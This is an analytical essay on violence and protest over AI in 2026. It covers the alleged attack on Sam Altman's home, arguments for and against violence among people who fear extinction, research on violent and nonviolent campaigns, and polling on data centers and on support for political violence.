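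The Vulkangruppe was attacking power lines and railways years before it mentioned AI data centers, and it would probably have continued even if none had been built. The attackers in Pisa and near Bourges objected to military research, and the cell at Meudon was also protesting war and surveillance.

The Montreal attack is harder to explain as a relabeling, because the vandals chose an AI institute just before an AI conference. The attacks in Indianapolis and on Altman's home may also be new, since Lubrano attributes both to people with no ties to a particular ideology or network. A handful of cases in one year is too few to establish a trend, but if violence over AI is growing, more of it should come from people who had no part in earlier campaigns.

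Anti-technology groups may find more sympathy if they attack data centers than if they burn railway cables, because many people distrust AI but few want to abolish electricity or railways. They would still have trouble turning that sympathy into an insurgency. Insurrectionary anarchists reject hierarchical organization on principle, and eco-extremists do not expect to win. Eco-fascists would accept a hierarchy, but they too have mostly relied on lone attackers and small cells, and their main enemies are other ethnic groups rather than AI companies.

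## Fear of extinction as a motive

Most people who fear that AI could kill everyone want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Unlike Kaczynski, they do not want to abolish technology. Nearly all of them reject violence, but two cases since late 2025 suggest that the fear can lead a few people toward it.

Fear of extinction is an unusual grievance because the harm has not happened yet. A worker who has lost her job can show what she lost, and her employer or the government can compensate her. Nobody can prove in court that AI will cause human extinction, and nobody would be left to compensate if it did. Many who fear extinction also believe that little time is left, which makes them less patient with hearings and elections.

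In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. People who fear extinction can therefore quote the industry's own leaders, while residents fighting a data center usually have to argue against the developer's assurances.

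### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, of attacking Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. In *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent alleges that he threw a lit Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him at the headquarters, where they found incendiary devices, a lighter and a jug of kerosene.

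He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman saying that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Villalobos says Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

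He had been writing about AI for some time. On PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and described the development of AI as "a race to the grave" (eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*). On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

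He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. The Next Web (2026) reported that in state court he faces two counts of attempted murder and nine other charges, with penalties from 19 years to life, and that he pleaded not guilty in May. The attempted murder counts concern Altman and a security guard at Altman's home, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

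Much of the dispute is about his intent and state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She later said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. On 8 July the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defense was not seeking it at that point. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). As of that report, no court had ruled on his guilt.

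Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were also trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. A housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him.

Federal prosecutors have been cautious about calling the attack terrorism. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. A document that threatened a list of executives and urged others to kill would support calling the attack terrorism. Psychosis would affect how responsible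 the defendant was, but would not by itself rule out a political motive.

### The argument for violence

The argument starts from the common belief that it can be right to use force against someone who is about to kill innocent people, if nothing else will stop him. Most people do not require certainty. They accept that police may shoot a man who is very probably about to set off a bomb. If AI developers are risking eight billion lives and governments will not restrain them in time, the same principle seems to permit force against the developers.

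The size of the danger appears to strengthen the argument for violence. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. On this reasoning, killing someone could seem justified even if the attack would almost certainly achieve nothing.

Two commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay against violence, gave other reasons why fear of extinction might lead to violence. One argued that people will defend themselves when the state gives them no recourse, and that nobody should hope that every clear-thinking person will hold back. The other, who was trying to understand attackers in order to dissuade them, thought they might hope to deter executives by making a well-paid and prestigious job dangerous. Opponents of AI regulation also link fear of extinction to violence, but they do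 so to discredit the movement. They say that people who really believed AI could kill everyone would already be bombing AI companies.

### Why people who share the fear reject violence

Yudkowsky is one of the best-known advocates of a ban on superintelligence and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His main argument against unlawful violence is that it would not stop AI. If Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, he writes, the company would fire and replace him. If one AI company collapsed, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. In his view, stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however certain the diagnosis is.

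This reply also applies to the arithmetic, because huge stakes magnify an attack's harmful effects as well as its helpful ones. By the same calculation, an attack that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million would cause 8,000 expected deaths. The reply is weaker when the aim is delay, because a few extra months might be valuable if governments used them to negotiate a treaty. But an attack on one executive is unlikely to delay AI development by months, and could easily make a treaty harder to reach.

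Violence could damage the coalition needed for regulation. *You can't trust violence* argues that violence would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent, and lead them to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that companies might begin treating employees who raise concerns as security threats. It also warns that damage to a data center could disrupt hospitals and emergency services that depend on it.

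Most people in the movement also think such violence is wrong. Zvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, explains that they often stress its uselessness because that is less obvious than its immorality. But an argument based only on results gives no reason for restraint to someone who becomes convinced that violence would work. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also gives a moral reason, that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. The comparison with a bomber is also weak, because force in defense of others is normally a last resort against an immediate threat, and opponents of AI can still vote, sue and campaign. Many AI researchers also believe that their work makes the technology safer.

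The estimate of danger could also be wrong. Nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from past cases, and experts' estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in 2016. If a thousand people each judge whether an attack would do more good than harm, and any of them can carry it out alone, the person who acts will probably have greatly overestimated the benefit, even if the group's average judgment is accurate. People who know this have reason to distrust their own conclusion when almost everyone who shares their fear disagrees with it. Yudkowsky does not rely on this argument, because he thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would very probably kill everyone.

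### Yudkowsky's case for lawful force

Yudkowsky wants states to use force if necessary. He proposes an international treaty that would gather the most advanced AI chips into a limited number of supervised data centers. In *TIME* magazine in 2023, he wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He says enforcing a law differs from an individual attack because people know the rule in advance and can avoid the force by obeying it. One commenter objected that governments can also use force unpredictably, and that Parliament had a better claim than Charles I to be upholding the law when it fought him.

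Critics say Yudkowsky's wording encouraged violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer, argued in a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira that it had helped cause the attack on Altman's home, and Shapira rejected the charge (Shapira, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*). Yudkowsky's position is consistent, since people can support the police and oppose vigilantes, but a careless reader could remember only that destroying a data center might be justified.

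### What the protest groups allow

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, rejects all illegal protest. Stop AI, founded in San Francisco in 2024, wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans and accepts civil disobedience. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, expelled them over tactics (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

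Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and counts property damage as violence, so arson would break its rules. When it planned a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in October 2024, an organizer wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group refused to work with anyone who had other plans. In February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office.

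In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly declared that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me" and then assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader of the group, during an internal dispute, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026). Callers then told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following April. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

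Moreno-Gama was much less involved with either group. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over about two years. None openly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He held no role and attended no events. He also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

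Both groups argue that they make violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". The two cases give this claim limited support. Stop AI's rules did not hold back Kirchner, one of its founders. But people who knew him could recognize the danger, and the person who wrote *You can't trust violence* phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. With Moreno-Gama, the groups enforced their rules, but once he stopped posting they had no way to watch or influence him. A ban protects a group's reputation, but it can end contact with the person who most needs to hear the arguments against violence.

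### Do warnings of extinction share responsibility?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. RealClearMarkets makes the same criticism of warnings by the heads of AI companies. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that he has long spoken publicly about the dangers of AI.

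Yudkowsky replies that leaders should and do tell their followers not to be violent, but cannot always succeed because some people are mentally ill. If a society stopped discussing any danger that might provoke an unstable person, it could not discuss serious dangers at all. Lubrano thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want a pause, and warns that ignoring their concerns can cause resentment.

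The warnings probably influenced Moreno-Gama, if the writings are his, because he wrote with the movement's vocabulary and sense of urgency. That does not make the people who gave the warnings responsible for what he did. Millions of people have heard them, and very few are alleged to have turned to violence. Whether a warning is reckless depends partly on how well founded it is and partly on what its audience hears about remedies. Telling people that a law could prevent the disaster gives them something to work for, and much more reason to stay within the law than telling them that everyone will soon die and nobody in power will listen.

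Some commentators also cite the Zizians, a small group that formed around the blogger Ziz LaSota. LaSota came out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry about AI, and the group combined that worry with militant veganism. Six people died in violence linked to the group between 2022 and early 2025: a landlord, an associate's parents, a US Border Patrol agent and two of the group's own associates. Prosecutors have charged several people. The landlord had been in a dispute with members over rent and was due to testify against some of them, and the agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop. None of the alleged targets was an AI company or developer. The killings are not evidence of violence over AI, though they may show how an isolated group can reason its way to violence.

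### What research says about violent campaigns

Yudkowsky also claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known evidence is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is greater participation, as nonviolent campaigns averaged about 150,000 more active participants. More people can join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and large crowds make soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

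Critics question the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. Movements may take up arms where peaceful methods have already failed, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Historians may also have missed peaceful movements that the police crushed early. Many campaigns in the nonviolent group included riots, and Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that unarmed violence, such as throwing stones, was associated with moves toward democracy. Success rates have also fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8 percent of violent ones. *You can't trust violence* adds that these campaigns sought independence or a new government, so the results may not apply to a movement that wants a particular law.

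Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, which more closely resemble a campaign for legislation. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of riots, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after Martin Luther King was assassinated, because people were less likely to riot where it rained. He found that violent protests moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points that November, probably enough to decide the election.

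The range is wide, and the method works only if rain that April affected the vote only through the riots. Riots do not always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. All of these events involved crowds with a widely known grievance, so they may not show how voters would react to a firebombing by one man.

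Violence by a few people could also help or harm the moderates in the same movement, an influence researchers call the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, who read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. When the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, support for the moderate group increased because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. The experiments measured immediate reactions to descriptions of groups, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts or changes policy.

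Other research suggests that the violent group itself loses support. In a 2018 experiment by the same three researchers, violence by anti-racist protesters reduced support for them and increased support for the white nationalists they opposed. In a 2015 study of 106 large nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that an armed wing had no consistent effect on success but tended to coincide with lower participation.

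Moderates can gain from the contrast only if the public can tell the groups apart, which may be hard with AI groups. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and both had to answer for a man who belonged to neither. PauseAI complained in a statement that some commentators used the attack to portray the whole AI safety movement as extremist. Even if moderates gained some support, legislators might become less willing to meet them, and none of these studies measured that.

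### Peaceful protest and resignations in 2026

People who fear extinction have acted peacefully much more often than violently, though often in small numbers. Elmore was on her way to a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. Stop AI took part in a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco in March. The crowd at one protest in the city would have fitted into a couple of commuter train cars, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. Hunger strikers can show how strongly they believe in the danger by risking their own health, without hurting anyone else.

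In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public concern about AI risk rose sharply. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considers current models low-risk.

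By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to quit too. Employees who stay may be able to prevent dangerous decisions, but those who leave can speak more freely.

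The resignations could raise or lower the risk of violence. They give campaigners credible allies and show that people inside the industry can object without breaking the law. They could also convince a frightened person that the danger is worse than he thought. The PauseAI member in Montreal responded to such warnings by joining a demonstration.

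## What polls show about AI and violence

Most Americans think AI is bad for society, and a growing share oppose building data centers near their homes. Few support political violence of any kind. There appears to be no national poll on whether people would accept force or sabotage over AI, so the evidence comes from separate surveys on AI and on violence.

### AI in general

In an October 2026 poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Critics felt more strongly than supporters, with 17 percent calling AI "extremely" bad and only 2 percent "extremely" good. People were less negative about AI's effect on themselves, which 50 percent called good and 49 percent called bad.

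In the same poll, majorities saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 percent), eliminate many jobs (65 percent) and increase economic inequality (54 percent). A third, or roughly 90 million adults, saw a high risk of human extinction. About as many saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

Poll results depend partly on the answers people can choose from. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July. Given the option, 35 percent said AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be equally positive and negative. Only 39 percent expected a negative impact, and 18 percent a positive one. Two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI. None of these figures had changed significantly since February and March.

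### Data centers nearby

Opinion on local data centers has changed much faster, though polls define "local" differently. Annenberg asked about "the construction of new data centers in your area". In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), University of Virginia researchers asked more than 3,200 adults about a new data center in their local area that would support AI. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asked about data centers within three miles of people's homes, and a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) used a distance of ten miles.

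| Poll | Date in 2026 | Location | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | January | Within 3 miles | 28% | 37% |
| POLITICO | July | Within 3 miles | 41% | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February to March | In your area | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June to July | In your area | 61% | 14% |
| National Security Institute | June | In your local area | 65% | Under 20% |
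| CNBC | October | Within 10 miles | 63% | 13% |

By October, opposition in the POLITICO poll had reached 50 percent. A Heatmap poll found that more than seven in ten Americans opposed new data centers near where they live, up from just over four in ten the previous fall. The percentages are hard to compare across polls because wording and methods differ, but each poll that repeated its question found a large increase. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds, and opposition among them also rose by about 12 points, so the increase was not caused by a change in who took part.

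Many people also changed their answers between the two rounds, some in each direction. Most opponents of data centers may never have dealt with an actual project. In a June poll by Milltown Partners, only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

However, people have voted the same way. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. These places were not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where a dispute already exists. In May, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) had concluded that opposition was intense enough to make grassroots activism and lawsuits likely.

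### Are people objecting to the building or to AI?

How many opponents a developer could win over depends on whether they object to the site or to AI itself.

Lundry thinks the November votes were about affordability, and that data centers were just the part of the problem voters could see. In May, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. The most common answers were higher energy or water prices (59 percent) and environmental harm (50 percent), but 44 percent also chose job losses from AI or automation, and 37 percent chose AI changing society for the worse (Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026)). In September, an AP-NORC poll found that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year (PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans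 and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026)).

An experiment at the University of Virginia suggests that much of the opposition to data centers is opposition to AI itself. The experiment compared reactions to data centers, distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People seemed to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the other facilities, but to judge a proposed data center by their views on the whole AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). The monitor has gathered more than 7,300 responses since June.

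Annenberg's results fit only part of this explanation. Between its two rounds, opposition to local data centers rose sharply while views of AI stayed the same, so growing dislike of AI cannot explain the increase. Frequent users of AI were also much less likely than nonusers to expect it to harm the country (29 percent against 54 percent), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent against 64 percent). General distrust of AI may explain why opposition was already high, and local complaints or news coverage may explain why it grew.

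Fewer polls ask about the companies separately. Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters in July for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. Eighty percent agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities when negotiating over data centers, according to ARI (2026). The true share is probably somewhat lower, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. Even so, resentment of the companies is clearly common among people who don't want to ban AI.

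### Party, age and sex

Democrats are more opposed to data centers than Republicans are, but polls disagree about whether the gap is growing. In POLITICO's poll, opposition rose from 33 percent in January to 53 percent in July among Kamala Harris voters and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters, widening the gap from 7 points to 20 (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026)). *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) described attitudes as increasingly polarized.

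In Annenberg's survey, opposition rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. The gap shrank from 18 points to 15, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Both polls could be right if the gap opened during the winter, before Annenberg's first round. The polls also group people differently, POLITICO by their 2024 vote and Annenberg by the party they identify with or lean toward.

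In CNBC's October poll, 80 percent of Democrats opposed a nearby data center and 4 percent supported one. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 24 percent supported one. Even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, more opposed one (40 percent) than supported one (29 percent). However, about 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation.

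The parties are closer on AI in general. In the ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called it bad for society, and Annenberg found that majorities in both parties want more regulation. AI thus still partly divides people along different lines from their existing loyalties, which makes the division harder to turn into an armed conflict between two sides.

Young people are more negative about AI than older people, although they often adopt new technology first. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Annenberg found that 70 percent of people under 30 and 57 percent of those 65 and over opposed local data centers. Opposition in the older group had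 risen from 41 percent in only a few months, so the age gap is narrowing.

Women are more likely than men to support a national halt to data center construction, according to Heatmap. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that sex and age divided people's views of AI more than anything else.

### Other countries

Public First asked people in 15 large countries about building more AI data centers. Support was lowest in the United States, at 26 percent, compared with about 30 percent in Britain, Germany and France, 65 percent in India and 74 percent in Nigeria, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026). In a later presentation, Public First (2026) called heavy opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". Many people in Europe may have no opinion yet, so low support there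 need not mean strong opposition.

Views of AI in general vary in a similar way. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of people in China said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure may not represent the whole country, because Ipsos surveyed people online and its respondents in China were more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Some may also have been reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes.

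### What happens when companies offer to pay

Opposition to data centers falls when pollsters mention a benefit. In January 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 31 percent of voters supported new AI data centers in their community and 44 percent opposed them. When he asked about data centers that would cut property taxes by 10 percent, 59 percent supported them and 18 percent opposed them, according to Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026).

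The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and it was higher among richer households. Another 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, nearly half the price of the project that divided Indianapolis.

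*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that companies can also weaken support for statewide moratoria by agreeing to pay for electricity and reduce local environmental damage. When the Rainey Center told voters about possible improvements to the electricity grid, 42 percent said this made them more supportive of data centers, a net gain of 33 points after subtracting those who became less supportive. Information about community benefits produced a net gain of 28 points, and a pledge to protect ratepayers produced 22. These reactions are self-reported, and some voters who said they became more supportive may have supported data centers already or may still oppose them.

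*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, argues that many Americans care more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices. Lower bills may therefore not be enough to win their support.

Rules on AI itself can also change opinion on local data centers. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for such rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. When it described a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to keep it out. That share fell to 38 percent when safety rules were attached, and 47 percent would allow the data center (AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026)).

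Support for a moratorium also depends on the alternatives offered. Milltown Partners found 49 percent in favor and 16 percent against. But when Morning Consult asked voters to choose between a moratorium and "clear rules" that included protection against higher bills, 23 percent chose the moratorium and 57 percent chose the rules, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026).

All of these questions ask people to assume that the developer will keep its promise, but a resident at a real hearing may not believe it. The polls therefore probably overstate how many opponents a developer could win over, but they suggest that many would bargain.

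### Polls on violence

Verasight may have come closest to polling people about the use of force over AI when it asked what they would consider doing if a company proposed a data center in their community. Forty percent would consider signing a petition against it, 28 percent contacting a local official, 26 percent speaking against it at a meeting and 20 percent attending a protest. Another 38 percent would do nothing. All the listed actions were lawful, so the results cannot show how many people would consider breaking the law.

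The Soufan Center has found online threats against data centers, but online monitoring cannot measure what share of the public agrees with them. PRRI's *Political Violence in America*, a survey of 5,735 adults between 21 November and 8 December 2025, covered AI only as a possible cause of violence. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought that false information generated by AI contributes "a lot" to violent actions in society.

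People who worry about attacks on AI executives often cite a poll about the killing of an insurance executive. In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Emerson College then asked 1,000 registered voters whether the killer's actions were acceptable. Among voters aged 18 to 29, 41 percent called them at least somewhat acceptable and 40 percent unacceptable. Among all voters, 17 percent called them acceptable and 68 percent unacceptable. A poll of that size would include perhaps 150 voters under 30, so the margin of error for that group would be about eight points either way.

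General surveys find much less support for killing. In PRRI's survey, 5 percent of Americans agreed that people who share their politics would be justified in killing an opponent who "poses a clear danger to the country". Seven percent said the same of damaging or destroying property as a form of protest. Half of those under 30 completely rejected property damage, compared with 83 percent of those 65 and over.

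Vaguer questions draw more agreement. Twenty percent of PRRI's respondents agreed that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save a country that has gone off track, including 27 percent of those under 30. PRRI suspected that the word "patriots" might be leading some people to agree, so it tried "everyday Americans" instead, and the result was 21 percent.

YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) covers 1,115 adult citizens interviewed from 27 to 30 April, days after a shooting outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner. Thirteen percent thought citizens could sometimes be justified in using violence to hold the government or politicians accountable, and 5 percent thought they might do so themselves. When YouGov asked about measures to protect the country from "radical extremists", 19 percent said physical violence could be justified and 11 percent said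 the same of assassinating political officials. Yet only 4 percent thought it appropriate to threaten political opponents with violence. Probably some respondents were imagining a dictatorship or an invasion, and others answered without much thought.

### Why polls overstate support

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer, Matthew Tyler and Clayton Nall suspected that vague questions and inattentive respondents explained much of the 8 to 40 percent support for partisan violence found in earlier surveys. In four experiments with 4,904 people, reported in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), they described specific acts of violence, so that everyone was judging the same thing, and tested whether people had paid attention to what they read. Inattentive people were much more likely to endorse the violence.

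With both problems corrected, the median estimate of support was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in the earlier surveys. Even under assumptions that favored a high estimate, support was at most about 7 percent. Nearly everyone, including many who called an attack justified, wanted the attacker to face criminal charges.

A simple formula shows why inattention matters so much. Let p be the true share of support, a the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and r the fraction of careless answers that happen to count as support. If careless people are otherwise like everyone else, then:

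observed support = (1 − a)p + ar

Suppose 3 percent of people support violence, 15 percent answer carelessly, and half of the careless answers count as support. Attentive respondents would add about 2.6 points to the poll's result (0.85 × 3), and careless ones would add 7.5 points (0.15 × 50). The poll would show about 10 percent support, more than three times the true figure. Even if nobody supported violence, it would show 7.5 percent.

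Careless or insincere answers can be common, especially among young people in online polls that anyone can join. When the Pew Research Center asked people in one such poll whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 percent of those under 30 said yes, though the true share is practically zero.

PRRI's figures are probably less inflated, because it recruited most of its respondents by mail from randomly chosen addresses. But two of the five possible answers count as agreement, so someone answering at random would agree 40 percent of the time. If 5 percent of respondents answered at random, true support for killing a dangerous opponent would be about 3 percent instead of 5.

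Careless answers cannot explain Emerson's 41 percent, however, because random answers inflate large percentages much less than small ones. If the same 15 percent answered carelessly and half of them chose "acceptable", true support among young voters would still be about 39 percent. More likely, people were expressing anger at health insurers or saying that they understood the killer's motive. Calling a killing acceptable after the fact is also easier than wanting another one. Still, the result suggests that many young people will excuse violence against an executive they regard as harmful, and some may see AI executives in the same way.

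Polls can also understate support for violence. Some people will not admit to a stranger that they approve of a crime. Westwood and his colleagues described attacks on people, so a respondent who condemned those attacks might still accept a fire at an empty data center. A useful poll on AI would describe such a fire, check that respondents had read the description, and ask the same question about a warehouse fire for comparison.

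Changes over time can still be informative if the share of people who answer carelessly stays steady. PRRI has asked its question about patriots since 2021. Agreement among Republicans peaked at 35 percent in August 2021, under President Biden, and was 19 percent in late 2025, under President Trump. Agreement among Democrats never exceeded 13 percent during Biden's presidency but had risen to 17 percent by late 2025. People seem to find violence easier to justify when the other party holds the presidency.

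### Sympathizers and attackers

Polls can estimate how many people would sympathize with an attack, but not how many will carry one out. If the 5 percent in YouGov's poll meant what they said, about 12 million American citizens would be prepared to use political violence. So few people commit political violence in any year that a survey of 1,000 people would almost certainly include none of them.

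The number of sympathizers can still affect what attackers can do. The Luddites of Nottinghamshire avoided being informed on partly because their neighbors sided with them. Someone who burned a data center today would depend on similar goodwill from friends who suspected him, and perhaps from a jury. Opposition to data centers is a poor measure of that goodwill, since many opponents may be appalled by arson.

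## Why few people with a grievance attack, and whom they choose

About half of American adults, 135 million people, are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to a Pew survey cited in the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). At least two attacks on people in the United States in 2026 were clearly over AI: the shooting at Ron Gibson's home and the firebombing of Sam Altman's. If there were no others, and one person carried out each, there was about one attacker for every 68 million concerned adults.

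A looser count could also include the five people charged over a June plot against an event at the White House, the two men who attacked the San Diego mosque, and two people police arrested after someone fired a shot near Altman's home on 12 April. That would bring the total to 11 people, or about one in 12 million, but AI was at most part of the motive in the first two cases, and nobody has established a motive for the shot.

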